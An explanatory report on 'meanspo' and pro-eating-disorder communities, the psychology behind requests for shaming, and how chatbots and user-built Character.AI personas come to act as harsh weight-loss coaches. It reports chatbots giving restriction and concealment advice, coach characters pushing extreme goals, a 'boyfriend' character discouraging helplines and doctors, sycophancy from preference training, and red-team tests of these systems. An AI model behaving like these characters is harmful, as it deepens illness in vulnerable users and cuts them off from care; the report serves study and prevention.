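# Chatbots as sources of "meanspo": how AI systems come to insult, shame and coach users toward disordered eating

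## What "meanspo" is and how it reached chatbots

What follows leaves out calorie figures, body weights, quoted insults, and methods of losing weight or hiding an illness, because these details can harm readers who are unwell. Anyone who is struggling, or worried about someone else, can start with a doctor. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, closed its phone line in 2023 but is still active, and its *Social Media, Eating Disorders, and Self-Harm Risk* (2026) is based on a survey of almost 2,700 people.

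"Meanspo", short for "mean inspiration", is harsh, shaming language meant to push someone to eat less. For years, people with eating disorders have posted it on social networks and asked strangers to direct it at them. Chatbots can now write these messages in place of strangers.

### The illnesses

An eating disorder is a diagnosable mental illness of eating and body image. The best known are anorexia nervosa (severe restriction, with an intense fear of gaining weight), bulimia nervosa (binges followed by attempts to undo them) and binge eating disorder (binges without those attempts). Restriction means deliberately eating less than the body needs. *Assessment of Accuracy, User Engagement, and Themes of Eating Disorder Content* (Lookingbill, Mohammadi and Cai, 2023) reports that eating disorders have a higher mortality rate than any other psychiatric disorder.

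Disordered eating covers harmful eating behaviour whether or not a clinician would diagnose an illness. *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment* (Chu, He and colleagues, 2024) places it on a spectrum between normal eating and a diagnosable disorder, and warns that popular restrictive diets can lead people towards online groups that encourage more harmful eating behaviour. Many people at risk from meanspo therefore have no diagnosis to mention.

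Many people who are ill do not feel ill, either. *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) explains that people with eating disorders often experience the behaviour as progress towards a personal goal or as part of who they are. Someone who sees it this way and asks for harsh treatment may sincerely believe they are asking for discipline.

### From separate websites to everyone's feed

A pro-eating-disorder community is an online group that encourages disordered eating or treats it as a way of life. The first ones had their own websites, and members called them "pro-ana", for pro-anorexia. *Disordered Eating in a Digital Age*, a 2012 study, reports that such sites offered material to inspire weight loss, techniques, and discussion forums. Some sites promoted eating disorders outright and helped visitors hide them from family and doctors. Others acknowledged the dangers and carried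 material on treatment.

That mixture persisted when the communities moved to general social networks. Branley and Covey (2017), in *Pro-ana versus Pro-recovery*, collected public posts about eating disorders from Twitter and the blogging site Tumblr on a single day in June 2014, then classified about 350 from each by hand. Posts in favour of disordered eating made up 26% of the Twitter sample and 14% of the Tumblr sample. On Tumblr, nearly half the posts attacked the pro-anorexia outlook, and another 14% encouraged recovery. Although the data cover only one day, they suggest that many people who post about eating disorders are not promoting them.

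*A content analysis of an online pro-eating disorder community on Reddit* (Sowles, McLeary and colleagues, 2018) describes these communities as a refuge for people who are ambivalent about treatment. One student told the magazine Dazed that the community on X (formerly Twitter) had given her comfort and attention, and that members check on people who seem to be in danger. Many members reject the "pro" label. Some account holders in Jezebel's *The Evolution of Online Eating Disorder Communities From Tumblr to Twitter Meme* say they only want somewhere to complain about their illness without judgment. Meanspo circulates in the same spaces, so people who come for company can easily encounter it.

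The platforms reacted differently. Reddit banned its pro-anorexia forums in 2018, TikTok redirects searches for the best-known terms, and Twitter stayed lenient. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compared the three and found that users everywhere voiced similar worries and sought similar support, while the weaker moderation on Twitter allowed closed circles to form in which pro-anorexia talk grew louder. Chu and colleagues offer a sense of scale. They gathered 2.6 million tweets on eating disorders, dieting and body image from late 2022 and early 2023, and grouped users by who retweeted whom. In the twenty largest groups, the pro-eating-disorder users were 38% of the people and wrote 55% of the tweets. (The search began from pro-eating-disorder terms, which inflates both figures. The imbalance between them is the more telling part.)

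Rules have not kept the material off stricter platforms. Public Health Post's *Community vs Discord* notes that TikTok bans content promoting eating disorders but still pushes it to vulnerable users. Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026), in *Blurring the Boundaries*, found pro-eating-disorder elements even in half of the 250 TikTok posts with recovery hashtags that they examined. They also obtained a month of viewing data from 42 people with diagnosed eating disorders. Participants who were shown more recovery videos were also shown more pro-eating-disorder videos, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. The correlation was still 0.81 after the researchers accounted for total viewing, so heavy use of the app explains only part of it.

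Members of these communities advertise for a "buddy" to lose weight with, or for a "coach" to keep them at it. *Radicalized by Thinness* (2023), a study of pro-anorexia groups on Twitter, found that such requests were far rarer than requests for mutual followers but drew more replies. Well before chatbots could fill this role, people wanted a personal taskmaster and others were willing to be one.

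### Thinspiration and meanspo

Thinspiration is images or text meant to motivate someone to become very thin. Most of it presents a body as an ideal to admire. Meanspo is a kind of thinspiration that uses insults, shame or harsh commands. Lookingbill and colleagues, who sorted 200 TikTok videos by theme, define it as thinspiration in "harsh, negative, and critical language". They class both kinds as content that encourages people to develop or keep up an eating disorder.

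Thinspiration and meanspo overlap more than their definitions suggest. *A content analysis of thinspiration images and text posts on Tumblr* examined 222 posts under the general thinspiration label. The pictures mostly showed thin women who matched conventional standards of beauty, while the text posts carried guilt-inducing messages about bodies and food. Shame was therefore already part of thinspiration, and meanspo uses it without the admiring pictures.

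Meanspo is also a social exchange, which a definition based on tone leaves out. In *Unveiling the "Toxic" World of #Meanspo*, Nova, Pfafman and colleagues call it an antagonistic form of online support, in which people directly solicit or share aggressive and insulting content. The word "support" fits because one person asks for the abuse, another provides it, and both may regard it as a favour. But of the 752 posts with the meanspo tag in their data from May 2020, more than 80% were not aggressive. That is one month on one platform, but it means that searching for the word is a poor way to find the abuse. The search returns mostly posts that insult nobody, and it misses insults that serve the same purpose without using the word.

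Chu and colleagues' glossary of community slang defines meanspo as being deliberately mean or insulting "to motivate someone to do something", which would also cover a drill sergeant or a bad-tempered running coach. Meanspo differs from ordinary strictness because its purpose is to make someone restrict their eating. A strict coach criticizes a performance, which the athlete can improve, and a competent coach stops when the athlete is injured. Meanspo attacks the person's body and worth, and no amount of restriction counts as enough. It doesn't stop at injury either. Branley and Covey found pro-anorexia posts that counted signs of hunger as success, and anyone who shares that outlook will read a warning from the body as encouragement.

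Praise for losing weight can also reinforce an eating disorder, though more gently. It rewards weight loss that has already happened, while meanspo makes people feel ashamed of their next meal before they eat it. Some people prefer meanspo for psychological reasons that go beyond a taste for harshness.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

Chatbots run on language models, which are programs that calculate which words are likely to come next in a text. Developers train a model on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the web, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. To answer a message, the model picks a likely next word or part of a word, adds it to the conversation, and repeats the process.

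A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) on chatbots and eating disorders complains that chatbots' source text mixes high-level scientific articles with low-level Reddit posts. A model can therefore learn how people write meanspo as well as the warnings against it. For research, Chu and colleagues further trained Llama-3, a freely available model from Meta, on up to 10,000 tweets from the pro-eating-disorder community, then had it write new posts on 27 topics, including meanspo. The training tweets rarely named those topics because the researchers had removed the hashtags, so the model had to extrapolate. Two eating disorder experts judged the harmful themes in its posts to be closer to the community's own than those in posts from an ordinary Llama-3 that had only been shown examples. The study shows that a model can learn the style from a fairly modest number of posts when deliberately trained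 on them, but it doesn't measure how often commercial chatbots write this way unprompted.

A language model trained only on web text will continue text of any kind, helpful or vile. Developers then use preference training to adjust the model towards replies that people, or a second model that imitates their judgments, rate higher. This makes a chatbot polite and useful, but it can also produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or give them what they want even when doing so is untruthful or against their interests.

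A chatbot's replies in a particular conversation also depend on its system prompt and persona. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, usually from the company that runs the service. It may assign a persona, which is a character with a personality and manner of speech for the chatbot to play, such as a language tutor. Users can often request or write a persona themselves. In this report, a coach persona is one that gives orders, checks on the user and verbally punishes lapses.

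Developers also train models to refuse some requests, but a model can over-refuse, declining requests it could safely have answered. Wang and colleagues point out that a chatbot that turned away every question about food, exercise or appearance would treat ordinary concerns as illness and leave people without useful guidance. To do better, it has to detect vulnerability cues, which are signs in a message that suggest an eating disorder. A user may state a diagnosis, but a cue can also be community slang or a remark about guilt after a meal.

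### The move to chatbots

In May 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) withdrew a chatbot it had planned to use in place of the people on its helpline, amid complaints that it gave harmful advice (Fortune, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*, 2023). That summer, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested three general-purpose chatbots for its report *AI and Eating Disorders* (2023). It gave each one 20 prompts, based partly on what people post in eating disorder forums. Of the 60 replies, 23% contained harmful content, all of it from OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Snapchat's My AI declined every time and suggested seeing a medical professional.

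Two years later, researchers posing as vulnerable teenagers still got ChatGPT to help them with restrictive dieting and hiding an eating disorder, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025), an Associated Press report. ChatGPT typically gave a warning before helping.

In a 2026 Pew survey cited by the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026), about half of American adults and 64% of teenagers said they use chatbots. The report adds that many users turn to them for emotional or mental health support. Wang and colleagues write that people affected by eating disorders increasingly ask AI assistants the kinds of questions they used to ask on forums.

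All of this evidence concerns advice on dieting, weight loss and concealment, and none of the tests asked a chatbot to insult anyone. The claim that requests for meanspo have also moved to chatbots is partly an inference from what the communities already wanted. Someone who advertises for a coach has to find a stranger who is willing, stays interested and answers when the person's resolve is weakest. A chatbot is available at any hour and keeps replying. Users also avoid having to ask another person for something shameful, which may matter more than convenience, though these studies did not measure this.

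The inference is surprising because chatbots are usually criticized for flattering their users. The Psychiatric Times commentary describes them as always agreeable, understanding and empathic, and never judgmental or confronting. It blames those qualities for the harm chatbots do to people with eating disorders, because a companion that validates everything will validate the illness. Meanspo consists of judgment and confrontation, yet chatbots trained to be pleasant can still abuse a user who asks for it.

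## Why people ask to be insulted and what it does to them

People who ask for meanspo probably do so for reasons that have little to do with enjoying pain. Most of the relevant research studied related subjects, such as the inner voice that many patients describe or the kind of feedback that depressed people choose, so each explanation of why people ask to be insulted involves some inference.

### An illness that feels like part of oneself

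Clinicians call a symptom ego-syntonic when it fits a person's values and sense of who they are, as food restriction often does. Someone who experiences restriction this way may not see harsh words about eating as an attack, because the words support their wish to restrict.

Pro-eating-disorder communities encourage this view. *The romanticisation of mental health problems in adolescents and its implications* (Ndour and Foulkes, 2025) reviewed 61 publications on how young people come to see mental illness as attractive or profound. According to one, pro-eating-disorder websites present the illness as part of a person's identity and a way of gaining control. In another, forum members described anorexia as a way to cope with stress and said it needed no cure. Someone who believes this has no reason to seek help for the illness and may well want help dieting.

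The attachment can remain after any pleasure in it has gone. *The Battle Within* (Tragantzopoulou, Mouratidis and colleagues, 2024) combined the findings of fifteen studies that asked people with eating disorders about their inner voice. Many found it intrusive and exhausting, yet the fear of losing it made recovery harder. Studies of this kind can show what an experience is like for the people who describe it, but not how many patients share it.

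### The voice that is already there

The inner voice is the part of an eating disorder that most resembles meanspo. It is a critical commentary on a person's eating, body and worth, which patients usually recognise as coming from inside their own heads. *The Dialogue study*, a plan for a trial of virtual reality therapy, estimates that 94% of patients with an eating disorder report one. That figure may be less reliable for eating disorders other than anorexia, because most research on the voice has involved people with anorexia. *Negative childhood events and the development of the anorexic voice* reports that some researchers treat the voice as a metaphor for the patient's own thoughts, while others see it as a separate entity related to the self.

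The eating disorder "voice" often seems friendly at first. *Emotional development in eating disorders*, another synthesis of interview studies, quotes a patient who compared the early voice to a "life coach" and saw no reason not to listen. As dieting turned into illness, patients found the voice more dominant and controlling. In the synthesis by Tragantzopoulou and colleagues, some patients compared its demands to bullying, while one likened it to a parent who offered comfort and advice.

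Cardi, Ward and colleagues (2022), in *A proof-of-concept study for the use of a computerised avatar*, asked 21 women and girls with anorexia and 18 in remission about the eating disorder voice. All 21 patients said the voice gave commands, was more powerful than they were, and was mostly obeyed. Nobody in remission obeyed it. All the patients associated the voice with anger, disgust, fear and sadness, but 18 also felt relief and 17 reassurance. Fourteen said it helped them cope with difficult situations or emotions, and eight said it kept them company. The participants in remission couldn't name anything helpful about it.

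If a hostile inner voice can bring relief, a hostile voice from outside might too. That is a guess, since Cardi and colleagues asked only about a voice the patients already had. They also questioned each group once, so the study can't show whether people recovered because they stopped obeying the voice or the reverse.

### Looking for someone who agrees

Psychologist William Swann's self-verification theory offers an explanation that isn't specific to eating disorders. According to the theory, people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when they think badly of themselves, because a stable self-image makes life more predictable. Someone who feels worthless may find a compliment unsettling because it doesn't fit their view of themselves, as criticism does.

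*Self-Verification in Clinical Depression* (Giesler, Josephs and Swann, 1996) tested the idea on 73 people: 28 with clinical depression, 25 who had low self-esteem but weren't depressed, and 20 with high self-esteem. The experimenter told each participant that two graduate students were writing assessments of their personality, and that there was time to read only one. Participants chose after seeing a short summary of each assessment, one favourable and one unfavourable. Everyone saw the same two summaries. Among the depressed participants, 82% chose the unfavourable assessment, compared with 64% of those with low self-esteem and 25% of those with high self-esteem.

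The participants seem to have wanted accuracy more than pain. Among those with low self-esteem, 22 thought one summary was more accurate than the other. All 11 who believed the unfavourable one chose it, and 8 of the 11 who believed the favourable one chose that. But in an earlier experiment that Giesler and colleagues describe, unfavourable feedback made people with negative views of themselves sad and upset, and they still asked for more.

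*Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?* (Kwang and Swann, 2010), a meta-analysis pooling many studies, found the same split between what people ask for and what makes them feel better. It compared the effects of praise with those of feedback confirming people's existing views of themselves, measuring each as a correlation from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a perfect one). Confirmation had a slightly stronger effect than praise on which feedback people sought (0.25 against 0.22, in 19 studies), but praise had a much stronger effect on how people felt about the feedback (0.29 against 0.13, in 25 studies).

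These effects are modest, and Swann helped to write both the theory and the review of its evidence. Gregg (2009), in *Is Identity Per Se Irrelevant?*, calls that evidence weak and circumstantial. The theory's supporters have also found limits. Swann, Pelham and Krull (1989), in *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?*, report that people with low self-esteem preferred hearing about their good points to hearing about their bad ones, and preferred criticism only when it was about something they already considered a weakness. For many people with eating disorders, that would be their body or their self-control, and meanspo criticizes both.

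Self-verification still doesn't fully explain meanspo. The unfavourable summary in the experiment described someone unhappy and lacking in confidence, which is far milder than the abuse people request online. According to the theory, people want feedback that matches their self-image, so insults much harsher than that image should lose their appeal. Perhaps they do for some people, but others may want something besides confirmation, such as an order to obey.

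### Coaches, punishment and devotion

*'You Are Not Alone, We've Got You'* (Tragantzopoulou, Fixsen and colleagues, 2024) analysed the language of 24 pro-eating-disorder websites and 43 healthy-eating sites in the summer of 2021. Both kinds gave commands, shamed bodies and asked readers to commit to a regime. The healthy-eating sites promised a happier, stronger self in return. On the pro-eating-disorder sites, people described themselves with disgust and treated punishment as the necessary consequence of eating.

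Some members of these sites offered themselves as "coaches". Their authority came from their own long record of restriction, and they didn't present themselves as health professionals. Some boasted of being harsh and controlling, and promised to hurt the people who signed up or to make their illness worse. Other members wrote that they were willing to be punished.

People who answer such an advertisement are probably already punishing themselves. On a site where members are expected to punish themselves for eating, a coach can take over the punishment and supply resolve when a member's own runs out. Nine of the 21 patients in the study by Cardi and colleagues said their inner voice gave them a sense of control, even though all of them felt weaker than the voice. Obeying a coach may similarly let a person feel in control of food by giving up control to someone else.

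Some posts went further and treated anorexia as a god. Members wrote prayers asking it for protection and guidance, and messages in which it demanded more effort from them. In these posts, the god both comforts and punishes, much as the inner voice does.

The researchers read only public posts and contacted nobody, so they couldn't see what coaches did in private conversations. But the danger of exploitation is clear. A coach is a stranger who asks an ill person to obey them, on a site that advises members to avoid treatment and keep their dieting secret. If the coach also wants something else, the people most likely to notice are those the member has learned to hide things from.

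### Earning a place in the group

Harshness can also be a sign of belonging. On the websites that Tragantzopoulou and colleagues studied, members wrote as "we", promised to keep one another committed, and warned against outsiders. Ndour and Foulkes name peer influence and the search for an identity as likely reasons adolescents romanticise mental illness, though part of their argument rests on general theories of adolescence.

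In an eating disorder, that search can turn into a need to prove that one is ill enough. *How Do the Psychological Functions of Eating Disorder Behaviours Compare with Self-Harm?* reviewed what people say their behaviour does for them. A third of the studies (47) described it as a way of influencing other people, for instance by showing distress or winning care and approval. Some participants felt they weren't sick enough to deserve help and concluded that they had to get worse first. Meanspo targets that doubt by telling people that they have failed so far but could still succeed, which may be why it can feel like encouragement to someone who wants to be accepted.

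### What happens to members of these communities

The most direct evidence on outcomes comes from *Detrimental Effects of Online Pro–Eating Disorder Communities on Weight Loss* (Feldhege, Moessner and Bauer, 2021). The study followed 1,170 members of a Reddit forum where users could display their height, current weight and target weight beside their usernames. All of them had changed these details at least once during the 15 months before Reddit banned the forum in November 2018.

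On average, members' weights and target weights both fell. Those who posted more lost more, while the statistical model predicted that the least active members would gain weight. Even members who were already very underweight lost weight. The study measured participation in the forum as a whole, so it can't isolate the effect of meanspo or of anything else members saw there.

Feldhege and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't establish that the forum caused the weight loss, either. Posting might make people more ill, but people whose illness is getting worse might also post more. The researchers also had to exclude 4,101 of the 5,372 people who had entered their details, because they had only one measurement. Members may be more likely to update their weight when it has moved in the direction they want, which would exaggerate the average loss.

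The changes in target weight are harder to interpret. Members who began with the lowest targets tended to raise them, while those with average or higher targets lowered theirs. Feldhege and colleagues suggest that members were adjusting to one another. Some of this convergence may be statistical, since extreme starting values tend to be followed by less extreme ones. More active members didn't change their targets any faster than others, which makes it less likely that exposure to the group drove the change.

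### What shame and criticism do

Experiments can separate cause from correlation, but they have to use mild interventions. *An experimental analysis of body checking* (Shafran, Lee and colleagues, 2007) randomly assigned 60 women to look at their bodies in a mirror either critically or neutrally. Those in the critical group immediately felt fatter and more dissatisfied with their bodies, and a self-critical thought grew stronger. Because assignment was random, the difference is good evidence that the critical scrutiny caused these effects. However, the effects soon faded, and a change in feelings about the body does not show that eating would change.

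Studies that follow people over time can at least show whether a suspected risk factor came before the symptoms. DeBoer and colleagues (2013) found that, among 82 female students in a prevention programme, fear of being judged badly by others predicted later body dissatisfaction and eating disorder symptoms. The evidence on low self-esteem is more mixed. *An update on the underlying risk factors of eating disorders onset* found 24 studies of it in adolescents, of which 12 reported that it directly predicted symptoms and seven found no significant link.

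Other studies show only that shame and symptoms occur together. Forsén Mantilla and Birgegård (2015), in *The enemy within*, examined nearly 7,000 young women, most of them patients, and found that those who blamed themselves more and accepted themselves less generally had more symptoms. In *Self‐Esteem and Repetitive Negative Thinking as Mediators*, people who had experienced more bullying in the past six months had more eating disorder symptoms in the past week (a correlation of 0.27). Bullying resembles meanspo more than self-criticism does because the abuse comes from someone else. But its victims haven't asked for it, and an eating disorder might itself attract bullies or make a person more prone to self-blame.

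Shame may not produce the restriction that meanspo is meant to cause. For *Bulimic symptoms in a sample of college women*, Dalley, Bron and colleagues (2019) surveyed 237 students. Women with larger bodies tended to report more body shame, and women who reported more shame tended to have more bulimic symptoms, especially if they were prone to act rashly when upset. If shame helps to bring on binges, an insult meant to stop someone eating could lead to a binge and then to more shame, though a survey can't confirm that sequence.

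Together, these findings make it likely that meanspo is harmful, but they don't show how harmful it is. A decisive experiment would require insulting people with eating disorders to see whether they got worse. Feldhege and colleagues say randomised trials of harmful online communities aren't feasible, and the same must be true of meanspo.

### When people say it helps

Feldhege and colleagues describe the support and relief from loneliness that members report as negligible beside the risks. Their data can't justify that comparison, because they measured weight but not support. They also raise a better objection from earlier research, that the support may depend on following the group's unhealthy norms. Even so, the group may be the only company an isolated person has, and someone told to leave would have good reason to ask what will replace it.

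Harshness may well motivate people in a narrow sense. Patients obey the inner voice, and eight of the 21 in the study by Cardi and colleagues said it gave them a sense of achievement. But motivating someone with anorexia to restrict harms them. There also seems to be no weight at which people feel they have lost enough. On the Reddit forum, the average target weight fell along with the average weight, so many members who lost weight were no closer to being satisfied.

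Harshness seems even worse at getting someone to seek treatment. *Help-seeking attitudes and behaviours among youth with eating disorders* reports on 14 women who had become ill in childhood or adolescence. They recalled that negative comments hurt them and increased their denial, while praise for losing weight kept their symptoms going. They also recalled that caring confrontation from someone they trusted helped. These are the memories of a very small group, but they suggest that a person can be direct about an eating disorder without being cruel.

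### What a machine might change

None of these studies involved a chatbot, so applying them to chatbots is inference. A chatbot would remove some of the limits that other people place on meanspo, starting with the risk of rejection, because it can be as insulting as the user likes without ending the relationship. According to Kwang and Swann, people with negative views of themselves stop seeking criticism when it seems likely to end a relationship. In a study of 50 people that combined criticism with rejection, the usual preference for feedback that confirms one's self-view reversed.

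A chatbot's constant availability could also make asking for insults a habit. *A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders* describes how seeking reassurance can become a cycle. Reassurance brings relief, the person begins to doubt it and asks again, and eventually the relationship suffers. If requests for insults follow the same pattern, a chatbot would let the cycle continue past the point where a human coach would lose patience.

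A private conversation with a chatbot could be riskier than a forum, where members sometimes check on someone who appears to be in danger. Nobody is watching the chatbot conversation, and the user might still get the abuse, but without the company of other members. However, a chatbot has no sexual or financial motives of its own and doesn't compete to be the thinnest, so it might be less dangerous for someone who would otherwise have answered a coach's advertisement.

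Insults that a chatbot writes on request may do less harm because they aren't anyone's opinion. The participants who chose unfavourable assessments thought a graduate student had studied their answers, whereas the chatbot has reached no such judgment about the user. If people want criticism because they believe it, they should find a chatbot's insults less satisfying.

The second half of the study by Cardi and colleagues suggests that knowing where distressing words came from may not protect people much. Participants used software to build a talking face, or avatar, for their inner voice. They recalled three things the voice often told them and picked the most distressing for the avatar to say. Although the participants had supplied the words themselves and the exposure lasted about ten seconds, 62% of the patients reported feeling distressed and another 24% a little distressed. Everyone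 rated the avatar's sound as a good or very good match for the voice. A chatbot that draws on weeks of a user's confidences might match it even more closely.

Every participant was willing to face the avatar again, and researchers have since tried the method as a treatment. In *A case series to test the acceptability, feasibility and preliminary efficacy*, ten patients with anorexia completed five to seven sessions in which they practised standing up to an avatar of their illness. A chatbot playing a coach could use much the same hostile voice, but no therapist would be present and the user would practise obeying it.

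## What users ask for and the characters built to supply it

Someone who wants meanspo from a chatbot can ask for a single insult, or can set up a coach and report to it for weeks. Requests fall into roughly five kinds: insults on demand, a strict coach, a companion who shares the disordered eating, a role-play with food restriction built into the story, and "tough love" requested without any mention of illness. A user may want several of these at once, and one character can supply more than one.

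The best evidence on the first four comes from *Character Flaws*, an early 2025 study by Graphika, a company that analyses online communities. Graphika's analysts searched five of the most visited platforms where people build and share chatbot characters, looking for harmful ones that were active on 31 January 2025. They also mapped eating disorder and self-harm accounts on X by searching for key terms and grouping the accounts by who follows whom, then looked through those accounts for posts and links about building personas.

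Building a character takes little skill. According to Graphika, someone with no technical knowledge can create and publish one in minutes.

### The five kinds of request

Insults are the easiest thing to ask for. Users only have to say what they want, perhaps with a remark about their body or a meal, and they expect abuse harsh enough to stop them eating. Graphika's analysts found characters built only to insult users. Many were K-pop stars or thin women who bully the user, much like the images and videos the community already shares, and they commonly opened with a demeaning remark. Some were advertised as fatphobic, though members of the community disagree about using contempt for fat people as motivation.

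A coach needs more from the user, who provides measurements and a target, reports meals and agrees to obey. Graphika's analysts call the scolding after each lapse "negative reinforcement", but "punishment" would be closer, since psychologists use the first term for strengthening a behaviour by removing something unpleasant. The coaches they tested pushed users towards increasingly extreme behaviour in controlling and demeaning language. The analysts also found that the community discussed harsh characters more widely than encouraging ones. This suggests that people are attracted to the harshness and don't just tolerate it, although discussion may not reflect use.

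Users of companion characters describe what they are doing and expect the chatbot to join in. When one of Graphika's analysts claimed to be fasting, a "buddy" character cheerfully replied that it was fasting too. These characters use the community's slang and mostly encourage the user, but a friendly character can also be cruel. When the analysts asked this one what it could do, it offered to send meanspo whenever the user was close to overeating. The human buddies whom people advertise for may become frightened or recover, but a character stays as ill as its description makes it, so the user never has to see it get better and leave.

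In a role-play, the user supplies a story and takes a part in it. Graphika found a boyfriend character that encouraged the user not to eat as part of the romance, and celebrity characters that acted as eating disorder coaches. Some characters opened with a scene in which they and the user harmed themselves together. The analysts think these characters probably meet a social need, since members of the communities often say they joined to feel less alone. That seems plausible, and it makes the role-plays harder to give up than insults alone, because a user who stops restricting may feel they are also ending a relationship.

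"Tough love" is the hardest request to classify. The user asks an ordinary assistant to be strict about a diet or frank about their appearance, and expects criticism without comfort. They don't mention an illness and may not think they have one. A healthy person tired of flattery could send the same message.

Nobody seems to have collected requests of this kind from people with eating disorders. The closest is a set of 97 questions that Wang and colleagues took from an online eating disorder forum. The posts often hint at illness without necessarily stating a diagnosis. But the posters were asking for help or advice, not harshness, so the set doesn't show how often people who leave their illness unstated want to be shamed.

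Winecoff and Klyman (2025) interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates about the risks of AI for people with eating disorders. Their paper, *From Symptoms to Systems*, distinguishes deliberate use of a chatbot to sustain an illness from incidental harm, in which an ordinary conversation interacts with an existing vulnerability. Building a coach to enforce restriction is deliberate use, but a user who asks for tough love could fall into either category and might not know which.

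The interviews also suggest that a chatbot can repeat users' self-criticism back to them even when they haven't asked for abuse. Richard Lopez, a psychologist who took part, described a young person venting about how terrible they feel while the chatbot mirrors their thinking. He thought the tool should stop at that point.

Winecoff and Klyman's experts add that people with eating disorders already use dieting apps as "cheerleaders". Besides counting and congratulating as those apps do, a chatbot can reply to the user, which may be what makes it a plausible coach. These are professional judgments, as Winecoff and Klyman chose not to interview patients, partly because discussing such conversations could itself be harmful. Two of their 15 experts were current or former Graphika staff, so the study isn't fully independent confirmation of Graphika's findings.

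### How far Graphika's numbers go

Graphika reports that one coach on Character.AI, the platform the community discussed most, had more than 3,000 chats and another had more than 5,000. A meanspo character there had over 15,000.

Those figures count conversations, so one user who starts a new chat every evening would add hundreds in a year. Someone who left after a character's first message could count as much as someone who talked to it all night. Some of the chats came from Graphika's own analysts. The figures show little more than that people other than the creators opened these characters.

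Searches also miss many coaches, because private characters don't appear in the results and a coach set up inside an ordinary chatbot has no public profile. Graphika's analysts count other kinds of harmful character but give no total for eating disorder characters, even public ones. So the chat counts may overstate the number of users while the searches understate the number of coaches, and there is no way to tell which error is larger.

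The analysts give only one sentence to their most important finding about ordinary chatbots. They write that they "easily produced" the same coach-style abuse with general-purpose chatbots built on popular frontier models, the most advanced of the time. They don't name the chatbots or say how many times they tried or how often they succeeded, so "easily" might mean that every chatbot complied at once or that a few did after some persuasion. The sentence is good evidence that these chatbots could produce such abuse in early 2025, but it can't support a comparison between companies, and developers have since released newer models.

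Graphika reports that members of the eating disorder network on X and Tumblr began building characters early, as another way to pursue an interest they already shared. They exchange advice on making coach characters as they once exchanged advice on dieting. Deleting a character therefore doesn't remove the people who wanted it or the people who know how to make another.

Erin McAweeney of Graphika told Teen Vogue that the same search terms also led her to characters that supported people, discouraged harmful behaviour or suggested alternatives. Her team was looking for harm, so *Character Flaws* contains little about them. A platform that removed every character whose description mentions an eating disorder would also remove these supportive ones.

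### Futurism's test accounts

In November 2024, two months before Graphika's search, the technology news site Futurism published an investigation of Character.AI. The platform was popular with teenagers, free and open to all ages, and it had no parental controls at the time. Reporters set their age to 16 and talked to characters they found with simple keyword searches.

Two of the characters presented themselves as weight-loss coaches and asked for the user's measurements and goal. The reporters gave figures at the low end of the healthy range, and one coach replied that this was too high. The other, which had logged more than 13,900 chats, approved a goal that would have left the user dangerously underweight and warned that it would accept no excuses. The coaches' instructions included severe restriction and excessive exercise, and one coach encouraged the user to keep her eating out of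 her family's sight. Much of this is dangerous diet advice rather than insult, but it differs from a bad meal plan in its commands and threat of disapproval.

A second group of characters romanticized eating disorders. One character was dating a user who had an eating disorder. Another found out that the user had relapsed and hugged them. Neither is meanspo, and a lonely reader might find both comforting. But the affection depends on the user being ill, so recovery would remove the basis for the story.

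The characters that offered support were in some ways the most worrying. Character.AI's users write these profiles, and Futurism found no evidence that any expert helped create the ones that claimed expertise. One "virtual boyfriend", with more than 2,600 chats, advertised comfort for people with eating disorders. When the reporters mentioned calling a helpline, it objected and insisted that only it could help. When they asked about seeing a doctor, it replied that doctors knew nothing about eating disorders and would harm them. Other supposed experts gave diet advice and set limits on eating when they should have suggested professional care.

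Someone who looks for a coach knows roughly what they will get. A person who opened the boyfriend character might have been looking for help, but its replies turned controlling just as the user, a 16-year-old, tried to get it, which made the chatbot an obstacle to seeing a doctor.

Futurism showed its transcripts to Kendrin Sonneville, who researches eating disorder prevention at the University of Michigan. She called them disturbing and said that people who seek out such characters are probably already at high risk. Researchers hadn't yet studied the effects of pro-anorexia chatbots well, she said, but older pro-anorexia material is known to increase the risk of disordered eating and poor body image. She expected the "dose" from a chatbot to be high because the conversation continues and adapts to whatever the person wants to know. Alexis Conasan, a psychologist who treats eating disorders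 in New York, was just as concerned about the characters meant to help. She said that advice many people consider healthy can harm someone with an eating disorder, and that a chatbot meant to help still lacks the training to do so.

Character.AI's terms of service already banned content that glorifies self-harm, including eating disorders. After Futurism sent questions, the company replied through a public relations firm that it would review the characters and remove any that broke its rules. It said it moderates characters on its own initiative and in response to reports, and that it was preparing new protections for users under 18. It then removed some characters, including the two coaches, but left others online. Reporters could still find similar coaches when they published, and Graphika's analysts found more on the platform at the end of January.

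Later writers have sometimes made the investigation sound broader than it was. In *Chatbots Are Dangerous for Eating Disorders* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a co-author write that Character.AI hosts dozens of characters that promote anorexia, often in the guise of wellness coaches, and illustrate the point with the reply about doctors. They cite only Futurism, whose reporters used "dozens" for suicide-themed characters and didn't count the ones about eating disorders. The reply came from the boyfriend character that advertised support. There may well have been dozens of pro-anorexia characters, but repeating the claim adds no evidence to the original handful of conversations.

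### What clinicians and patients describe

People with eating disorders were using general-purpose chatbots well before either investigation. According to *AI is acting 'pro-anorexia' and tech companies aren't stopping it*, a 2023 Gulf News article, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that some users of an eating disorder forum with over 500,000 users were already using ChatGPT.

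For *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) consulted eating disorder specialists before testing chatbots on questions about food. The specialists confirmed that their adolescent and young adult patients sometimes use chatbots for guidance. One therapist compared chatbots to an "instructional magazine", especially for people in the early stages of an eating disorder. The specialists were most concerned about patients who experience the disorder as part of themselves, avoid treatment, and may look to AI for support that doesn't challenge their beliefs.

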